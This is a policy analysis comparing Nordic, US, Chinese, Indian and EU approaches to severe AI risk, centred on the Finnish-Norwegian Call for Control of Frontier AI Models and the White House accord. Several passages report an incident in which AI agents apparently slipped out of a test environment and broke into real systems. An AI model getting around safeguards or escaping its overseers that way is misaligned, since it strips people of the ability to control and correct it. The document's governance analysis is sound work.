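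Principles such as transparency usually apply to "AI systems", whoever makes them. The Danish experts started instead from a short list of companies, so they could ask what each one gains from the way it builds its products. Matthias Spielkamp makes a similar distinction when he complains that governments are losing control of the companies, not of the technology.

This approach is also useful for severe risk, since a handful of companies train the frontier models. But a company's size is an imperfect guide to danger, because a fairly small company can train a dangerous model, and people can misuse a model that its developer has given away.

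In December 2024, Denmark's digitalisation ministry turned to the benefits of AI in *Strategisk indsats for kunstig intelligens* (2024), a plan with three guiding principles and four initiatives. Elektronikfokus' *Strategisk politisk indsats skal bane vej for AI i Danmark* reported that ministers wanted to put citizens at the centre, make Danish companies competitive and have Denmark lead the world in using AI in the public sector. Promoting AI does not contradict the government's concern in February about large American companies, but a public sector that leads the world in using AI will probably buy much of it from them.

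In Sweden, the criticism of power comes from the political left. *Makten över framtiden* ("Power over the future"; Fjaestad and Vinge, 2026), published by the think tank Tankesmedjan Tiden, sets out eleven points for a progressive AI policy. The first is about research and innovation. The second is headed "Regulations are an asset", which is close to what the Norwegian speaker told the Hiroshima countries. The third calls for an active labour-market and distribution policy, which reflects the old Swedish idea of helping workers move between jobs. Fjaestad and Vinge also connect democratic control of AI to more transparency and better public understanding.

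Maja Fjaestad thinks the main problem comes earlier, with politicians who aren't yet treating AI as a political question (Säfvelin, 2026, *Politiken måste intressera sig för AI*). Langsikt wants politicians to agree about AI early, while Fjaestad and Vinge seem to want them to start arguing about it. These aims can be compatible, because the parties can hardly reach a lasting agreement on taxes and ownership if they have never argued about them.

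### AI as a resource in Sweden and Finland

The official Swedish text is more like the Danish plan. In December 2023 the government appointed an AI Commission to propose ways to strengthen the development and use of AI in Sweden. The Commission's *Roadmap for Sweden* is nearly 70,000 words long, and it was translated into English by AI with "fairly minimal" human editing. The translation took a few days instead of several weeks, which is a good example of the productivity the Commission wanted for the whole country. It is also an example of the transition Mofoss worries about, since most of those weeks would have been paid work for a translator.

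Finland started earlier, and its Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment published the final report of a national AI programme in 2019. Most of the report's eleven key actions concern competitiveness, data, skills and public services, but the last three are about changes to work, a trust-based and human-centred use of AI, and security. Finland's best-known contribution is *Elements of AI*, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor launched in 2018 to teach the basics to one percent of Finns. Langsikt asks for the same sort of public education in its tenth commandment.

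Nothing in that programme suggested that a Finnish president would help launch a call for control of frontier models seven years later. But politicians in 2019 were thinking about a different technology, since the best language models then struggled to write a coherent page.

### Superintelligence and human rights

The strongest treatment of severe risk comes from two public bodies in Norway. The Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) advises the Storting and the government on new technology, and the Norwegian National Human Rights Institution monitors human rights in the country. In December 2025 they published a report in Norwegian on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence (Teknologirådet, 2025). The report describes four scenarios for 2030, which differ in who controls the superintelligence.

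In its report *Generative artificial intelligence in Norway*, the Board (Teknologirådet) had already described AI as increasingly powerful and versatile but harder to understand and control.

Who controls a superintelligence matters a great deal for human rights because the European Convention on Human Rights binds states. Someone whose government violates her rights can take it to court, and eventually to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, but she can't bring a case there against a company. A state that controls a superintelligence is at least legally answerable for it, whereas if a company controls it, she has to argue that her state failed to protect her.

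That argument can succeed. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Strasbourg court held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, because the authorities had known about the danger and failed to act. A lawyer could say the same about a state that ignored warnings about AI. But Norway can't close a data centre in another country, as Turkey could have closed the tip, so the court would have to decide what a small state could reasonably have done. A ruling against anyone would also come too late to help if nobody controls the superintelligence.

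Scenarios can show that a danger is possible and who would have to deal with it, but not how likely it is. They are useful to Norwegian politicians for thinking about control before anyone has it, while a country can still slightly influence who gets it.

In *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid*, an essay for the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences, Anders Sandberg of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm asks Swedish decision-makers to take the AI companies' own warnings seriously and plan now for a radically different world. He cites the Hugging Face attack and evidence that developers already use AI to speed up the development of stronger AI. In a passage quoted in Omni's *AI-forskaren*, he argues that once an incident is too large to ignore, it is probably too late to intervene. This is persuasive for the largest disasters, but it may be too pessimistic for smaller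 ones, since developers and governments did respond to the Hugging Face attack.

### Where the texts agree and disagree

| Text | Main concern | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's AI strategy (2020) | Trust | Seven ethical principles |
| Nordic expert group | Trust | Joint strategy and research centre |
| Finland's AI programme (2019) | Resource | Skills, data and better services |
| Sweden's AI Commission (2025) | Resource | Measures to speed up development and use |
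| Denmark's strategic plan (2024) | Resource | More use by companies and public agencies |
| Langsikt's Ten AI Commandments | Resource | Shared gains, Norwegian infrastructure and expertise |
| Danish group on tech giants (2024) | Corporate power | Action on the largest companies |
| Fjaestad and Vinge (2026) | Power and distribution | Regulation and labour-market policy |
| Langsikt's advice to the government (2023) | Severe risk, with other harms | Accident register, liability, international rules |
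| Teknologirådet (2025) | Severe risk | Scenarios of who is in control |

The labels describe the main emphasis, and some are debatable. Langsikt's commandments, for example, also include a good deal about trust and dependence on foreign companies.

Nearly all the papers assume that the state should do more than set rules. They call for it to train people, share data, pay for research and, in several cases, help build models. Several also reject the idea that a country has to choose between regulation and innovation. The Nordic countries had similar ideas about oil, education and labour policy long before AI.

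Nordic views differ on where the danger of AI lies. Some experts worry about trust and want public agencies to explain their decisions. Others worry about corporate power and want to change how a few companies behave. Those who treat AI mainly as a resource may see the greatest danger in using too little of it. A speaker for the Norwegian government told Japanese businesses that AI could be worth 500 to 600 billion kroner a year to Norway, "real money we risk leaving on the table". The speaker put this at about 17 percent of GDP, but Norway's GDP is more than 5,000 billion kroner, so the share would be closer to 10 to 12 percent.

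The two texts with the most serious treatment of severe risk are a think tank's advice and an advisory report, neither of which a government has adopted as its principles. The official strategies deal mostly with what Nordic governments can do at home, such as reforming an agency, funding a supercomputer or teaching a course. These governments can do little about frontier models without other countries, which may be why the subject reached Nordic heads of government as foreign policy.

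## What does the Finnish-Norwegian Call for Control of Frontier AI Models ask for, and who signed it?

The Call asks companies to test frontier models before release and let outsiders evaluate them. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an international institution. When President Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Støre of Norway launched it on 21 September 2026, it had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The United States and China, where companies build nearly all frontier models, did not sign.

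### The text

The Call is about 240 words long. It opens with one sentence on the benefits of AI and one on the risks. The leaders then write that they have recently seen capable AI systems get around testing safeguards, exploit vulnerabilities and break into real systems. They name no company or incident, which kept the text from reading like a complaint about one American company. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) linked the passage to the Hugging Face attack, as the two leaders did in interviews. The leaders also cite warnings from scientists and executives that AI development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

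Their central demand is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". None of the five earlier texts on severe risk contained this demand. The leaders don't define these three terms, which can mean different things. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff gave the agents their task, so there was human direction. But the company missed warning signs, a failure of oversight, and could not keep the agents inside the test environment, a failure of control.

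The next three demands are each addressed to a specific party. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". "Mandatory" is an odd word here, because only a state can make a test compulsory for a company, and the leaders don't ask anyone to pass a law. They say that evaluators must be qualified and have "sufficient access to assess risks", which is more than the G7 or the companies at Seoul said about access. But they don't specify who chooses the evaluator or what happens after a bad result.

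Testing before deployment would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the attack happened during a test. In an interview with the news agency NTB, published in Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), Støre said companies need internal controls and inspections, and must be able to stop dangerous development and warn others about it. These broader duties would cover a test that goes wrong, but the Call does not include the duty to be able to stop.

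The leaders call on governments and regional organisations to develop common standards and become more transparent, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". But governments can share only the reports they have, and the leaders don't explicitly ask companies to report incidents to them. Governments are also asked to make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and evaluations they can trust. A country that can't afford its own testing institute could then rely on someone else's results.

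Finally, the Call asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". In the English text, this means states would meet when AI capabilities cross a threshold, whoever built the model. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, includes a summary from NTB in which the institution would instead summon states that cross the limits, which would make it something like a court. The leaders don't say where the thresholds should be or what the states should decide when they meet.

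Under the coding rule used for the five earlier texts, the Call contains seven of the ten demands, one more than the Hiroshima principles:

| Demand | Mark | What the leaders ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Required | People direct, oversee and control AI |
| Testing before release | Required | Companies test models before deployment |
| Independent evaluation | Required | Qualified outsiders get enough access to assess risks |
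| Incident reporting | Required | Governments share reports of serious incidents |
| Capability thresholds | Recommended | A possible institution convenes states |
| Verification | Recommended | A possible institution makes it possible |
| International institution | Recommended | UN members explore creating one |
| Security of model weights | Absent | |
| Red lines | Absent | |
| Control over pace | Absent | |

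### From a dinner in Lapland to the UN

In mid-September, Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were warning about the pace of AI development. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who leads a team at Anthropic, had written that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone within the next decade. Støre said that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he was already discussing a political response with colleagues abroad and planned to raise the subject at the UN the following week.

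The comparison with arms companies suits the United States well, because it licenses its arms makers and buys much of what they produce. It suits Norway less well. Støre's government could step in at Kongsberg, the Norwegian arms company, because the state owns just over half of it. But it could not take charge of OpenAI or an American arms company, so he needed other governments.

The idea for a joint statement came up about a week before the launch, at a dinner for European leaders in Rovaniemi, in Finnish Lapland, that was officially about the Arctic. Støre and Stubb agreed to lead the effort, and a week of phone calls followed. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that when Støre texted Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're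 in." Støre flew to Canada the day before the launch to discuss the plan with Carney.

Stubb and Støre had about a week to write the call, while the OECD's members took about a year to write their principles. The short time probably explains much of what the call leaves out, since twenty governments can agree in a week that capability thresholds should exist, but not on where to set them.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told Støre before the launch that he welcomed the initiative, and he welcomed it publicly on the day. According to WAM (2026), he urged member states to explore creating an institution, in almost the same words as the Call. He also encouraged outside experts, including people at frontier AI companies, to work with the UN's scientific panel on AI. His support can keep the subject on the UN's agenda, but only the member states can create and fund an agency.

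When asked on NRK what a call like this changes, Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, didn't claim it would change much by itself. He said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool available, because the research frontier belongs to a few companies in a few countries.

### What the leaders chose not to ask for

The leaders wanted to concentrate on managing the risks, according to Enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report on Stubb and Støre's interview with Politico. They did not ask for a pause or a slowdown. Stubb said he and Støre were not prophets of doom, according to another Greek outlet, Infocom. His three main worries were biological weapons made with the help of AI, cyberattacks by AI agents, and autonomous systems used in lethal attacks. Of these, only cyberattacks are recognisable in the text of the call.

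In the Norwegian press release, Stubb said people could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he preferred to cooperate. In the Finnish version, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the third option is to withdraw, so only Norwegian readers learned that he had decided against slowing AI down. Støre came closer to making a demand about pace, saying in both countries' announcements that the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people stay in control. In the Call itself, the leaders describe the rapid development of frontier models as a source of serious risks but make no demand about its speed.

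On this point 20 governments therefore asked for less than the head of Anthropic had nine days earlier. There are sensible reasons for this, since a pause in the countries that signed would stop very little frontier development, and demanding one might have put off governments that are trying to build their own AI industries, such as the United Arab Emirates. But the leaders also don't say that a company should hold back a model that fails its tests, which they could have said without asking anyone else to slow down.

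They also left the form of the institution open. Stubb told Politico that he and Støre would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, but he didn't want people to reject the idea just because the UN would be in charge. DCNews took this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the UN. Støre would not say whether the work should happen in the UN or in regional groups. He pointed out that France was working on the subject as chair of the G7, and that a G7 agreement would include the United States.

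The signatories had at least three different institutions in mind:

- Stubb and Støre's model, the IAEA, has a founding treaty and its own inspectors.
- Carney proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired for seven years. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It has no treaty behind it and can't force anyone to follow its standards.
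- Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention, as governments did for climate change. In that approach, states first sign a general treaty and negotiate specific duties later. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported his speech to the General Assembly six days after the launch.

This is probably why the leaders wrote "explore" instead of "create". A government could sign without choosing among these models, committing money or accepting inspectors. The leaders also set no date, so nobody can say that governments have missed a deadline. The red lines campaigners had set one a year earlier, also during the UN's annual meeting, when they demanded an agreement by the end of 2026, as Transformer reported.

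### The comparison with the atomic energy agency

Støre told NTB that nuclear technology can produce both electricity and weapons, and that governments responded with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. The agency came first, in 1957, eleven years before governments agreed on the treaty. This helps his case because it shows that states can create an institution before they settle the main rules. But the United States proposed the agency, and both the United States and the Soviet Union were founding members.

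Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, put seals on containers and install cameras. Many states have also signed an additional protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and look for traces of nuclear work. The agency cannot punish anyone, but it reports violations to its members and to the UN Security Council.

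Much of this work is bookkeeping. For each plant, inspectors calculate:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find 97 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the agency treats as enough for one bomb. Real measurements have margins of error, but the method works because stealing plutonium reduces the amount left at the plant.

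A thief who copies model weights leaves the original where it was, so the same calculation would show nothing missing. The copy is also easy to hide, because a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Unlike plutonium, which is radioactive and very hard to make, a stolen file emits no radiation and is very easy to duplicate.

Inspectors can also measure how dangerous uranium is. Most power stations use fuel with less than 5 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and weapons typically need about 90 percent. Nobody can read a model's abilities from its weights in this way. Evaluators have to run the model and test it, and they may miss abilities that others later find with better tools.

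Chips are a closer parallel to uranium. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses, so inspectors could find the large data centres and count the chips inside. But the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and inspectors can't tell which from a count. They would need records of how the chips had been used, which companies treat as trade secrets. Once trained, a model can also run on far fewer chips than it took to train.

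The largest difference is political. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, don't have to open all their sites, and they choose which civilian ones to offer for inspection. The agency mainly checks that other countries aren't building weapons. An AI agency would have to focus on the United States and China, since most of the models worth inspecting are there. If those two had the same exemption, its inspectors would have little to inspect. The comparison shows that rivals can accept inspection, but it is a poor guide to how an AI agency would work.

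### Who signed

| Region | Signatories at the launch |
|---|---|
| Nordic countries | Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo (Finland), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland) |
| Rest of Europe | Kristen Michal (Estonia), Friedrich Merz (Germany), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Pedro Sánchez (Spain), Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission) |
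| Asia and the Middle East | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), Lawrence Wong (Singapore), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates) |
| Africa | William Ruto (Kenya), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |
| North America and Oceania | Mark Carney (Canada), Anthony Albanese (Australia) |

The list of signatories comes from the President of the Republic of Finland. Two of the 22 signatories are Finnish and one represents the European Commission, so they represent fewer than the 22 countries given in several news reports. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and heads of state or government signed for the other countries.

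The text stayed open for other leaders to endorse. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the day after the launch, which may reflect one more signature or a counting error. A week after the launch, the Irish Times still reported "more than 20 leaders", so few others had joined by then.

Ten of the 20 countries had also joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The other ten include all four Nordic signatories. The Call is more demanding than the Bletchley Declaration, but the two countries whose companies it mainly concerns did not sign it, though both had joined Bletchley.

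Some signatories have influence over AI companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides where it may export those machines. The European Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, which apply to any company that offers such models in Europe. But Commission President Ursula von der Leyen did not sign on behalf of the EU's 27 member states, and only eight of them signed for themselves.

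### Who did not sign

The US did not explicitly say why it stayed out, but Trump told the UN that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI, and The Irish Times noted that the proposed institution sounded a lot like one. Trump had also vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. China gave no public reason. Its ambassador told the Security Council that week that he wanted a global framework based on consensus, so China doesn't seem to object to a UN role. Stubb thinks guardrails are in both countries' interest and hopes they will join once enough others have.

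The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to negotiate a global AI agreement of his own while the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. Støre said he would welcome this because the G7 and the G20 are more focused than the UN. The UK's absence therefore looks like a disagreement about who should lead.

France may have had a similar motive. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) speculated that France preferred launching its own text to signing someone else's. France had called the Security Council's meeting on AI that week, where its foreign minister asked for global governance in terms similar to Støre's. President Macron has also launched a Paris Call on AI safety. Finland and Norway both signed it, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, which makes the guess more convincing.

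Italy, Poland, Japan and India were also missing from the signatories, without a stated reason. Sweden was the only Nordic country that did not sign, and Stubb and Støre didn't explain its absence when they announced the Call. Sweden had held a general election eight days earlier, which made the timing awkward, but that doesn't establish why its government didn't sign.

### What is Nordic about the text

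Officials outside the Nordic countries have also made the central demand, human control of AI. At Bletchley in 2023, China's vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, said that people "should ensure AI always remains under human control", according to Courthouse News. President Xi still uses similar words, as The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* pointed out, though he has not agreed to slow development. Computer Weekly reported that the Bletchley signatories also listed "appropriate human oversight" among their concerns. Because Norwegian, British and Chinese officials can all sincerely use such a phrase, it is weak evidence of national tradition.

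The Call does not mention trust between citizens and the state, jobs, welfare, unions or retraining, though Norwegian officials stress these themes elsewhere. In a speech to Japanese and Norwegian businesses, a Norwegian government speaker described the space between an AI system and the citizen as part of the social contract. Another told the Hiroshima countries that criminals using AI are after people's trust as well as their money, and that high trust gives them something to attack. Leaving these themes out was probably necessary, because the leaders of Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates could hardly have signed a description of the Norwegian social model.

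The most plausibly Nordic idea in the call is that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. This resembles universal welfare, applied to countries instead of people, and the Nordic countries have long been generous donors of foreign aid. But Wu also said at Bletchley that every country has a right to use AI, whatever its size or strength, and Kenya and South Africa had their own reasons to want this idea in the text.

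The Call's references to international law and the UN also fit the Nordic countries, but mainly because those countries are small. A country of six million people has little power over American or Chinese companies, so it gains from rules that bind everyone. This is also true of Ireland and Singapore, which have about as many people as Norway, and either government could have written the same text.

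## How do the United States, China, India, the European Union and Japan frame the same risks?

The main texts from the United States, China, the European Union and Japan all address severe AI risk, but they differ on who should control it. The American text leaves control to companies, the Chinese text gives it to states, the European text gives it to companies under a regulator, and the Japanese approach lets each country choose its own method. The declaration from the summit India hosted in February 2026 is about sharing the benefits of AI and doesn't mention severe risk. In all five places, some influential people disagree with the official position.

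### The United States

On 29 September 2026, eight days after Stubb and Støre launched their Call, President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced most of the text. Each company promises four layers of checks:

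1. Internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for chemical, biological and cyber threats, and to stop them from hacking or from getting into technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

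The design resembles the way large American companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee. The energy company Enron had an outside auditor and an audit committee too, yet it hid its debts and collapsed in 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public board to inspect auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The AI companies have adopted the structure without the enforcement Congress added. They have no common auditor and no agreed way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though they promise to meet regularly to develop standards.

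The auditor's job is also limited to assessing whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that a company runs its biosecurity test on every model without finding out whether the test is effective.

The Accord creates no new legal duty, though Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). But the signatories wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and said their board committees "will aim to" meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

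The United States treats free enterprise as a means to national strength. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump credited American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but also acknowledged "new national security considerations". On the day of the AI Responsibility Accord, his vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump himself described the approach as "self-policing", according to a law firm's summary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task*, 2026).

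Elsewhere in the government, officials worry more about enemies misusing the models than about the models themselves. The Justice Department set up a task force against misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The Accord's promise about hacking therefore adds something new, because it covers harm a model might do without being told to. The companies almost certainly had the summer's incidents in mind.

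Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. In official American documents, the term can now refer to any AI, including a chatbot that helps people find a government form, while campaigners use it for the AI they want to ban.

The June order also led to a voluntary system in which officials examine frontier models before release, but the government kept the details confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked the president to publish them because outsiders can't judge a safety review without seeing its rules.

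Several states have passed laws instead. California's act on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in one incident. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. Under New York's act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed three months later, they have 72 hours to report. Illinois has also legislated on more ordinary harm. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI that discriminates against workers or applicants.

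Even California's reporting duty has a large gap, because loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A developer could argue that it didn't have to report an escape like the Hugging Face attack, which hurt nobody.

The dispute between Washington and the states doesn't follow party lines. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) profiles Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature who used to work in sales at Google. His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 Trump's staff wrote that they were "categorically opposed" to it, and it died in the state senate. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary, with 69.5 percent of the vote.

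*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", an old American argument for letting them try out laws before Congress does. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, replied that the companies need one standard for all 50 states. The two may disagree less about severe risk, because Fiefia would leave catastrophic dangers that cross state lines to the federal government.

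The Accord is best read as the position of one administration. Trump has so far tried to override state laws with an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), none of which is a statute. The leading bill in Congress would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but one of its two sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

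### China

President Xi Jinping gave the clearest statement of China's position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, offered four "observations", which an opinion piece on Common Dreams (2026) relabelled as principles:

1. **Openness:** Countries should encourage open-source AI, share technology and use AI to modernise their industries.
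2. **Security:** They should set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control".
3. **Inclusiveness:** AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations.
4. **Solidarity:** Governments should recognise the UN's role, agree on a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" and help poorer countries to build up their abilities.

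Near the end Xi also asked for measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI. But a Chinese national standards committee had already made preventing loss of control a principle of its AI safety framework in 2025.

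Xi's meaning of "control" is less clear. Arcesati notes that Chinese officials use "controllable" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot that gives a truthful account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests when a user asks for one is under control in the technical sense, because it follows the user's request, but not in the political sense. It would also break China's 2023 rules, which require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Xi and the leaders of Finland and Norway all ask for human control, but even if they agree about runaway agents, they may disagree about this chatbot.

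Arcesati doubts that Xi shares the worries of AI safety researchers abroad, though Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks could mean he thinks some dangers come from the models themselves. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real shift. She argues in the same collection that Chinese leaders treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and that they now have a commercial reason to take up foreign concerns. The two views are compatible, because a government that adopts safety language to win customers may still end up with better tests, especially if the customers ask to see the results.

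Xi wants states to handle most AI governance. He gave companies no duties in the speech, and internationally he relies on the UN and on the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body in Shanghai that China proposed a year earlier. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes the organization as a bid to compete with the United States over global governance. She won't believe it is making progress until a broader range of countries has joined.

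China's framing draws on the political ideas of sovereignty and development. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) calls AI an "international public good" that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. Under an initiative that Xi launched in October 2023, every country should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its social system, and suppliers should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to. In Shanghai, Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and to putting one country's security above that of others. He did not name a country, but the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China on security grounds.

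Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, an average of seven or eight a year for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. The more valuable offer is probably Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

Chinese interests also conflict over open models. Schaefer points out that as training costs rise, companies need more revenue and are tempted to stop giving models away. She adds that releasing a model becomes riskier as it gets more capable, and she expects more testing before release. Arcesati mentions press reports that the government may restrict foreign access to open models, but says it's unclear whether officials fear the models or just want to keep the know-how at home. Because the party controls the press, the lack of open disagreement with Xi is weak evidence that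 Chinese experts agree with him. Some of them signed the scientists' 2024 statement on red lines, which was much more specific than anything in his speech.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts China's commitment to cultural diversity. Beijing often calls for respect for other cultures, but she finds it hard to imagine it supporting the language model Taiwan is building on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters.

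### India

India's contribution is the New Delhi Declaration, which participants in the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted in February. The first list of endorsers has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and all five Nordic countries. The total later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

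So many rivals could sign because of how the text is worded. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk". On safety, the participants say only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and they recognise "industry-led voluntary measures". Most of the text concerns access to computing, skills, science and energy-efficient AI. The participants also take note of several shared resources, including a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy.

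The danger described in this text is exclusion from AI's benefits. The participants wrote that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Exclusion is a serious concern in India, which has about a quarter of the world's tuberculosis cases and too few radiologists. Software can already read chest X-rays for signs of the disease. A delay in getting that software is also a severe risk for a patient in a district without a radiologist, although participants at Bletchley would not have described it that way.

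The declaration's motto is *Sarvajan Hitaya, Sarvajan Sukhaya*, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". It adapts an ancient Buddhist phrase about the welfare and happiness of the many, or *bahujan*. In Indian politics *bahujan* came to mean the lower castes, and in the 2000s a party representing them replaced the word with *sarvajan*, "everyone", to attract upper-caste voters too. The phrase has been used to bring together people with different interests, which suits a declaration that both Washington and Beijing could endorse. A second Sanskrit motto in the text means "the world is one family".

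The participants also promise to respect "national sovereignty", which probably made the text easier for the Americans to accept. The term is popular partly because each government can decide what it means. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Trump's officials announced "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", by which they meant that other countries should adopt American technology and write their own rules. China uses the word to defend its political system and to criticise American restrictions.

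India's government acknowledged that AI could pose severe risks when it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Its domestic guidelines of November 2025 include plans for a safety institute and a database of AI incidents. But one of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and the guidelines conclude that India does not yet need a separate AI law.

Officials have gone back and forth on this. In March 2024 the technology ministry told companies to get government permission before offering unreliable AI models to the public. Start-up founders protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. Welfare for all is also harder to agree on when some Indians have to pay others. In December 2025 a different part of the government proposed that AI developers pay royalties for the works they train on, and Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented.

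### The European Union

The EU set out its position in a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, which grew partly out of expert guidelines from 2019. The guidelines call for AI to be "lawful", "ethical" and "robust", and base four principles on fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can find out how a system reaches its results.

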